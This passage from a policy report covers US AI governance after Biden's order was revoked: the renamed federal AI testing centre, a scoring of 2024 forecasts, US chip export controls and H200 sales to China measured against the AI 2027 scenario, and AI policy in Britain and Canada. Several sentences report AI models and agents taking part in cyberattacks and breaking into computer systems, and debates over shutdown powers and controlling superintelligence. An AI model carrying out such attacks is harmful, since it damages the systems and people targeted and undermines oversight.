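The second renaming followed an executive order of September 2026 that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which borrows the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Biden's order used the same section. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021, in a defence bill passed over Trump's veto, and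 it has remained in place through two changes of president and the change of term.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists tasks that closely match those SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy, reported from the 2025 announcement. The main difference is that "SI" replaces "AI". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that guidance to the Marine Corps likewise keeps its rules on security, privacy and responsible use under the new name.

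Changes in leadership probably mattered more than the new name. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent director. The administration had hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its counterpart.

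Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, had described a plan in October to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

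The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The report that it had stopped publishing is a little too broad, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and has issued guidance under the centre's newest name on handling incidents during training and testing. But neither publication shows how safely an American frontier model performed.

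*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, includes officials from the "AI Safety Institute" among the few people who know about Agent-2 in 2027. The institute's name, a small detail, was out of date within two months. The underlying assumption that government testers would work closely with both the companies and the White House has held up much better.

### The arguments for and against the reversal

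The Republican Party said in its platform that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a fuller case in *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024). It argues that Biden regulated AI indirectly, through orders and agency directives, instead of waiting for Congress. It prefers the approach of Trump's first term, when the White House told agencies not to hold AI to "an impossibly high standard" that would keep society from enjoying its benefits. Other conservatives objected that the Defense Production Act was never meant for collecting reports on private research.

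The other main argument for reversing the rules was competition with China. If AI decides which country leads economically and militarily, rules that slow American companies help China, and diversity requirements take effort away from building better models. The Trump administration extended this argument to foreign regulators, which is why the centre's mandate includes resisting them.

There is little evidence that Biden's order slowed anyone down. In November 2024, with the order in force, R Street itself argued against new subsidies by noting that private investment in AI had reached "historic levels". A supporter of the reversal could answer that the burden had barely begun. Commerce had not finished its reporting rule, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered more companies every year as training runs grew. That is a reasonable argument about the order's future effects,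 but anyone who makes it accepts that the order had done little harm so far.

Critics of the reversal mostly focus on the information the government no longer has a right to obtain. Brookings had warned that the reporting rules were among the few legally binding transparency requirements for the most powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the fact that safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, even if the evaluators appear independent.

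The voluntary accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 addresses part of this criticism. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, commission independent assessments and set up board committees to receive the results. These commitments are broader than Biden's reporting duty. However, the accord is only "morally binding", and by November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

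Biden's order probably wouldn't have prevented the 2026 incidents in which companies disclosed that their models had taken part in cyberattacks. It could have required developers to give the Commerce Department their test results on models' cyberattack abilities, but it gave the department no power to stop them. Losing this requirement matters most when a company finds something alarming and would rather keep quiet, though neither side can show how often that happens.

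### Scoring the forecasts

Brookings made its forecasts in mid-2024, when Kamala Harris was still the "likely nominee", so they were conditional on a Trump victory. The others came after the election. R Street published in election week. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) on 7 November. The Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024) appeared on 18 December, and Just Security, a law and policy website, published its analysis around the same time. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2025), of the Swiss business school IMD, wrote *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside* three days before the inauguration.

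None of them gave probabilities, which limits what scoring can show. The table scores a prediction as right or wrong only if its author called the outcome likely, expected or certain. Statements that something "could" or "may" happen are too vague to score, even when it did happen.

| Prediction | Source and date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump repeals Biden's order | R Street Institute, November 2024; Carnegie Endowment, December 2024 | Revoked on his first day | Right |
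| Reporting duties for developers end | Brookings, mid-2024; Just Security, December 2024 | Ended with the order | Right |
| Some elements of the order survive | R Street Institute, November 2024 | Agency governance and security testing continued | Right |
| AI becomes a reason to loosen energy and permitting rules | R Street Institute, November 2024 | Order on data-centre permits, July 2025 | Right |
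| Republicans push back against "woke AI" | R Street Institute, November 2024 | Order on government purchases, July 2025 | Right |
| Extreme risks keep attention, civil rights lose it | Brookings, mid-2024 | The centre's mandate names cyber, biological and chemical risks | Right |
| Minimal federal oversight in the immediate future | Center for AI Policy, November 2024 | No binding federal safety duty replaced the old one in 2025 | Right |
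| States step in | Center for AI Policy, November 2024; Evenett and colleagues, January 2025 | California and New York passed frontier-model laws in 2025 | Right |
| Differing state laws create pressure for federal standards | Evenett and colleagues, January 2025 | White House framework and bipartisan House draft in 2026 | Right |
| Controls on technology exports to China tighten | Carnegie Endowment and Just Security, December 2024; Evenett and colleagues, January 2025 | Tighter in April 2025, then looser for some AI chips from July | Wrong |
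| Trump radically scales back federal work on best practices | Center for AI Policy, November 2024 | NIST and the renamed centre kept writing guidelines | Wrong |
| Repeal could disrupt or eliminate the institute's testing | Center for AI Policy, November 2024 | Testing continued | Too vague |
| The institute's position "appears secure" | Carnegie Endowment, December 2024 | It survived, but lost its name and several leaders | Too vague |
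| Change may be more "evolutionary than revolutionary" | Just Security, December 2024 | Sudden for the reporting duty, gradual for agencies | Too vague |
| Trump might favour voluntary commitments | Brookings, mid-2024 | Voluntary accord in September 2026 | Too vague |

Nine of the 11 scorable predictions were right, but several were easy. The July 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, to provide cheap and plentiful energy, and to stop "woke" government. Anyone who copied those promises into a forecast would have matched R Street on three rows of the table. Predicting the end of the reporting duty also required knowing that the duty had no legal basis other than the order.

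Evenett and colleagues noted that states had acted first on data breaches and consumer privacy, and that businesses had later asked for one national standard. They expected the same pressure over AI in the long term, but it came much sooner. In May 2025, four months after they wrote, the House voted for a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. The 2026 House draft is more than 250 pages long and includes mandatory outside audits for frontier developers, according to the accounting firm EY.

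Campaign promises were little help in predicting the institute's future. R Street said it did not know whether Trump would accept "a new AI bureaucracy devised by Biden" or move decisions back to the White House. His administration accepted it in 2025 and began moving decisions back in 2026. R Street also declined to predict whether Republicans would override state AI laws or embrace open models, since both questions divided the party. Those refusals score nothing in the table, but they were more informative than Carnegie's word "secure". A forecast about an agency is easier to score if it covers separately whether the agency will exist, what its budget will be, whether it will publish its findings and who its director will report to.

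None of the six forecasts described anything like the accord of 2026, with its outside assessments and board committees. By then, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the investors who first led AI policy in Trump's White House, had stepped down. The Associated Press links the president's change of course to the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI. Regulation had also partly reversed direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in a 2026 executive order resemble those in the order Trump had revoked, although the new order's oversight of frontier models is voluntary. A forecast from 2024 could reasonably have given some probability to a reversal after a frightening incident, without knowing what the incident would be.

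The error on export controls is harder to excuse because it didn't depend on anything going wrong with AI. Carnegie, Just Security and IMD all reasoned that both parties wanted to keep advanced technology from China, so controls would continue or tighten. Just Security named Sacks as a key adviser and took his appointment as a sign of both lighter regulation and a tougher race with China. But an adviser who wants American companies to win that race may also want them to sell their chips abroad, as the chip companies themselves wanted to do. The six forecasts were most confident on issues where the two parties seemed to agree, and three of them were wrong about one such issue, export controls.

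## US chip export controls under two presidents

AI scenarios often assume that the United States will only tighten its controls on selling AI chips to China, whichever party governs. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, forecast that China's share of advanced chips would stay near its 2024 level of 15% through 2027, compared with 75% for the United States. It added that the White House could tighten the controls further once it took an AI arms race seriously. In *AI 2027*, the White House tightens them in August 2027, and before Trump's inauguration several think tanks expected him to tighten them too. The assumption fits the Biden years well, but since April 2025 the Trump administration has changed chip policy about once every three months, sometimes tightening the controls and sometimes loosening them.

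### Tightening under Biden

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. The rule covered a chip only if it combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold China versions with slower connections.

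A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of connection speed with one based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Exporters needed a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some less powerful chips, and the bureau normally refused licences for China. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay under the limits.

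The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls again in December 2024, when it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In mid-January 2025, days before Biden left office, it published two more rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip factories and packaging firms should check the companies whose designs they produce. The AI diffusion rule extended licensing to almost the whole world.

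### How the diffusion rule worked

The diffusion rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on chips and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers.

The first tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without applying for individual licences. The third tier was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for these destinations.

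Almost every other country was in the second tier, which capped each country's purchases. From 2025 through 2027 a second-tier country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 each. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the country's allowance. Data-centre operators that met American security standards could apply for much more.

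Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would do nothing for American security. A week before Trump's second term began, the company also praised his first administration for sharing American technology with the world.

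On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the bureau said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The bureau was rescinding the rule because, it said, the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

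| Countries | Under the diffusion rule | After May 2025 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US allies such as Britain and Japan | No individual licences | No licences | No general licence requirement, but limits on data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | National caps | No licences | Licences, with an exception for some US-related buyers |
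| Other second-tier countries, such as India and Poland | National caps | No licences | Same as for allies |
| China, Russia, Iran | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused | Same, except for some chips sold to China |

Most second-tier countries could therefore keep buying as many chips as they could afford. About 40 countries still needed licences under older rules, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

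The withdrawal may also have helped Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. According to critics cited in Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*, the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule opened a gap in that requirement. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said Chinese subsidiaries had "very likely" bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips "at scale". An industry source estimated the number in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said nothing had changed for it because the government had already told it by letter that it needed a licence.

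On 31 May 2026 the bureau stated in guidance that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). If the critics are right, the most important effect of dropping a rule about third countries was on China, and the government took a year to correct it.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had been free to sell to China under Biden. The administration said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it began issuing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling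 China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

The H200 decision was a bigger change, because the chip is roughly six times as powerful as the H20 and both Biden and, for almost 11 months, Trump had kept it out of China. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

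The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026, without public comment. The bureau would now consider applications for China case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the sale will not take factory capacity from them
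- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to US customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Officials also seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's effort to make its own chips while the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

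Those reasons conflict with the case for the original controls. If China's AI companies are short of computing power, every H200 they buy helps them, regardless of its effect on Huawei's sales. Whether selling the chips is worthwhile depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers would otherwise make up the shortage, which neither side can know in advance.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. The new rule, which took effect on the 19th, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The bureau also formally rescinded the diffusion rule and required licences for five more countries, which it considered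 likely smuggling routes.

| Date | Change | Direction | Policy it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | Tighter | Biden's, which allowed the sales |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule not enforced | Looser | Biden's |
| July–August 2025 | H20 licences granted | Looser | Trump's, from April |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | H200 sales allowed | Looser | Biden's, which Trump had kept |
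| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies abroad | Tighter | Trump's, as critics had read it |
| July 2026 | Controls eased for the United Arab Emirates | Looser | Earlier limits |
| November 2026 | Remote computing and five countries covered | Tighter | Trump's |

Only the withdrawal of the diffusion rule looks like a typical result of a change of president, with a new administration dropping its predecessor's last-minute rule within a few months. The H20 reversal happened entirely within Trump's term. The H200 decision overturned a Biden policy, but a scenario updated in November 2025 to reflect Trump's record would still have been wrong about it.

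Both presidents have kept the best chips out of China since 2022, but they have differed on how far behind the best a chip must be before China can buy it. Trump never approved Blackwell sales to China, although Nvidia asked for them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Four years of policy support assuming a permanent ban on the newest chips, but the performance limit for chips that China can buy has risen from a TPP of 4,800 to 21,000.

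### Licences and deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Nvidia had originally told customers to expect their first chips by mid-February (Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025).

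Deliveries began later in the year. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, which includes all its licensed Hopper chips, such as the H200. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $18 billion at the same price, so Nvidia probably had not counted most of it as sales that quarter.

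On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. The January rule, which allowed the shipments, was still in force.

### What H200 sales do to the lead in AI 2027

In the story's August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. To see how much the H200 decision could change that, suppose all ten approved companies had received their full 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in total.

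The world total can be estimated from smuggling figures. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. That implies a world stock of about 22 million H100 equivalents (660,000 ÷ 0.03) and a Chinese stock of about 2 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world total will grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. At that rate, it would reach about 33 million by mid-2026 and 85 million by August 2027 (22 million × 2.25^1.67). Each H200 counts as one H100 here because the two chips have about the same TPP, although the H200's larger memory makes it better for running models.

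| Date | China's stock before the sale | Increase from 750,000 H200s | China's share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, from Epoch AI's figures | 2.0 million | 38% | 9% → 12% |
| Mid-2026, at the story's 12% | 4.0 million | 19% | 12% → 14% |
| August 2027, at the story's 10% | 8.5 million | 9% | 10% → 11% |

These figures count the H200s as additions to the world's stock. By August 2027, the American lead would fall from 7.0:1 to about 6.4:1. If the chips instead came out of American companies' supply, which the certification is meant to prevent, the lead would still be above 6.3:1. Halving the lead by adding to China's stock alone would take about 8.5 million H200s, 11 times the approved maximum.

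The plot would change little too. DeepCent uses almost all of China's computing power and works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips. If research pace rose in direct proportion to computing power, which overstates the effect, the extra 9% would raise DeepCent to about 54% of OpenBrain's pace. It would then fall behind by 14 days a month instead of 15.

The sale matters more if the chips arrive early or go to one company. At 40% of full speed, 75,000 H200s could perform the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's reporting threshold in about 39 days. With the 10,000 chips that some companies received, the same training run would take about 290 days.

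The assumed US lead over China also matters more than the H200 sale. AI Futures Project's figures for 2024 imply a lead of five to one. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the project later assumed 87% for the United States and 11% for China in 2026, or about eight to one. Some of the difference between these ratios reflects changes over time and in what the figures count, but the full difference is several times the effect of the largest sale the licences allowed. A scenario author should therefore settle the baseline before modelling H200 sales.

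### Smuggling, Chinese chips and Beijing's limits

US policy is only one influence on how much computing power China has. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025 (90% range). The low end is close to what indictments and investigative reports document. The range spans 1.3 million, which is more than the total number of H200s that Washington approved. Legal sales could also replace some smuggled chips, in which case China's net gain would be smaller than the number of chips licensed.

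Smuggled chips are expensive, however. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if they could easily get chips another way, so the two governments' combined restrictions were still having an effect.

Chinese alternatives have improved since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C can train and run AI models, but no Chinese chip yet matches the H200. *AI 2027* puts Chinese production about three years behind. Both supporters and opponents of sales cite this gap. Nvidia argues that Huawei will take the Chinese market if American companies can't compete for it, while supporters of controls argue that H200 sales would relieve China's chip shortage.

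The H200 sales mostly failed because Beijing limited them. In 2025, soon after Washington relented on the H20, Beijing had also told Chinese companies to stop buying that chip because of security concerns, leaving 700,000 chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. CNA cites a report that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. In the August 2027 calculation, 200,000 chips would raise China's share from 10% to 10.2%.

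Beijing had reason to refuse the H200s because it wants to build up its own chip industry and depend less on the United States. It was also wary of the route the chips took. The 25% cut made the sales attractive to Trump, but the chips had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect it. Beijing reportedly feared that they contained hidden vulnerabilities as a result, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

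This helps to explain how *AI 2027* could miss the H200 decision and still get China's computing power about right. It gave China 12% of the world's total in mid-2026. EU 2031 quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5%, measured by electrical power. A scenario that correctly predicted the licences but assumed China would accept every chip would probably have been less accurate.

That Beijing will keep refusing is also a political assumption, and its position could change quickly. Chinese companies want more American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and allowed under the export rules. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list price. If Beijing cleared the Hong Kong stockpile, 600,000 H200s could enter China within weeks, without any new decision in Washington.

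### Support for tightening in Congress

The belief that both parties want tighter controls is more accurate for Congress than for the White House. In November 2026 three Republican committee chairs demanded testimony about chip smuggling from Huang, Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel. They also called for Congress to add four export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). One was the AI OVERWATCH Act, the chip-export bill that had passed committee in January.

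The immediate cause was a scandal that led Huang to resign on 12 November, after reports of several affairs, including one with a Chinese executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). On 1 December he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours, saying that the relationship had not compromised national security and that Nvidia complied with export law. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, though he did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, accused Huang of "willful blindness". Meeks plans public hearings once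 Democrats take control in January.

The administration is less united. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick reportedly disagree about chip exports, and senators wanted to question them together, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the November rule but said in the text that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Chip policy can therefore change when the president starts listening to a different cabinet secretary, even if nobody leaves office.

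For now, the executive branch sets the total processing performance (TPP) limit, and it could raise or lower it again as quickly as it did for China in January 2026. Unless Congress writes a limit into statute, there is little reason to assume in a scenario that the controls can only tighten.

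## Changes of government in Britain, Canada and South Korea

Since mid-2024, a new British government has left the rules for frontier developers largely unchanged, and Canada's AI bill has died without Parliament voting it down. Both happened in systems where an election promise ought to be a better guide to future AI law than it is in the United States. The prime minister's party normally has a majority in the elected chamber or is close to one, while a US president often has to bargain with a hostile Congress. South Korea passed its AI law while it was removing a president, and his successor from the opposing party kept it.

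### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose not to write a general AI law. By 2022, according to the research overview *From Turing to Tomorrow*, ministers were asking existing regulators to supervise uses of AI lightly and avoided regulating the underlying technology directly. In November 2023 Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models that developers shared voluntarily. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, published in February 2024, called the institute the world's first government-backed organisation of its kind. In the same document, the government accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once governments understood the risks better.

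Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The Commons has no equivalent of the filibuster, and by convention the House of Lords does not block bills promised in the governing party's manifesto. A forecaster who relied only on the manifesto would probably have put the chance of a frontier AI law by the end of 2026 well above 50%.

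The government became vaguer about AI legislation within two weeks of taking office. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Its list of about 40 bills included none on AI. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece that argues for AI legislation, says a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024 and a consultation was expected in late 2025. Neither had appeared by spring 2026.

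Labour's original bill would have required companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report. The government postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, because it did not want to discourage investment in AI. US influence and growth policy were therefore hard to separate, and the government could have delayed the bill without any US demand.

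Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, next planned a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright. The bill had concerned a handful of AI developers, and adding copyright made it harder to pass because the government now also had to settle a dispute with the creative industries. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were already fighting a proposal to let AI companies train on protected work unless its owners opted out. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, before he had introduced the bill.

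Labour acted faster when it faced a specific scandal and already had a bill it could amend. For weeks in early 2026, the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of women and children on the social network X. That February, Keir Starmer's government proposed amending a policing bill to make chatbot providers protect users from illegal content, Ziady (2026) reported in *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*. The proposal could be counted as a success for a forecast that "Britain will regulate AI", but it has nothing to do with testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

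Labour also changed the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, nearly four months before the Trump administration renamed its American counterpart. It would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Supporters thought this gave a body of technical experts a clearer mission, while critics objected that the government was dropping work on harms people were already experiencing. The institute continued to test frontier models but still had no legal power to demand access to them.

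### A third prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. The governing party stayed the same, but the organisation of AI policy changed within days. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created three years earlier. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the AI Security Institute moved to a new department at the centre of government, the business department took over AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the culture department got the team that builds AI tools for public services.

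The government said it wanted to spread technology expertise across all departments. Ball notes that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend Cabinet, but that it was unclear how much of this work he would oversee. One consultant told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that by 11 September ministers were admitting that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. Even a change of leader within one party can delay officials' work by months, which matters in a scenario where AI advances quickly.

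Reports of AI agents breaking into real computer systems increased the pressure for a law that summer. In August Narayan said that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September a member of the House of Lords proposed a "kill switch", a legal power for the state to order an emergency shutdown of an AI model. The government refused, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

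That month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such a system. Its second reading, the first main debate on a bill, was scheduled for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support.

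At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit, but the law does not forbid training itself. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train in the United States and sell in Britain. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in a British court, it had to drop its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

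Burnham's position changed sharply in November. In July, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm. The AI Security Institute had just warned him by letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. A cyberattack had also forced the welfare department to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. He admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

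Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. Burnham hopes to have it signed at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

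The only bill in the announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It tightens security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced a bill on frontier AI or set a date for one. Labour has been in office for 29 months without imposing the duty it promised in its manifesto.

There is a serious case for waiting. Narayan says Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, and it got that access without a law. If testing became a legal duty with penalties, companies might share less or launch their models later in Britain than elsewhere. Supporters of a law reply that the companies can stop cooperating whenever they like. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in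 ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's autumn plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

The MP Liam Byrne raised a related problem with Burnham. According to the transcript Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene. He also credited Sunak with creating the institute, which has now served three prime ministers from two parties, although any of them could have closed it without a vote in Parliament.

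### Canada's lapsed bill

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The rest of the bill would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses.

AIDA would have applied mainly to "high-impact" AI systems. The companies responsible for them would have had to:

- assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results
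- check that these safeguards worked and keep records
- publish a plain description of how each system was used
- tell the minister if a system caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm.

The minister could have ordered an audit or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaking the main duties could have cost a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly making available a system likely to cause serious harm, the limits were C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

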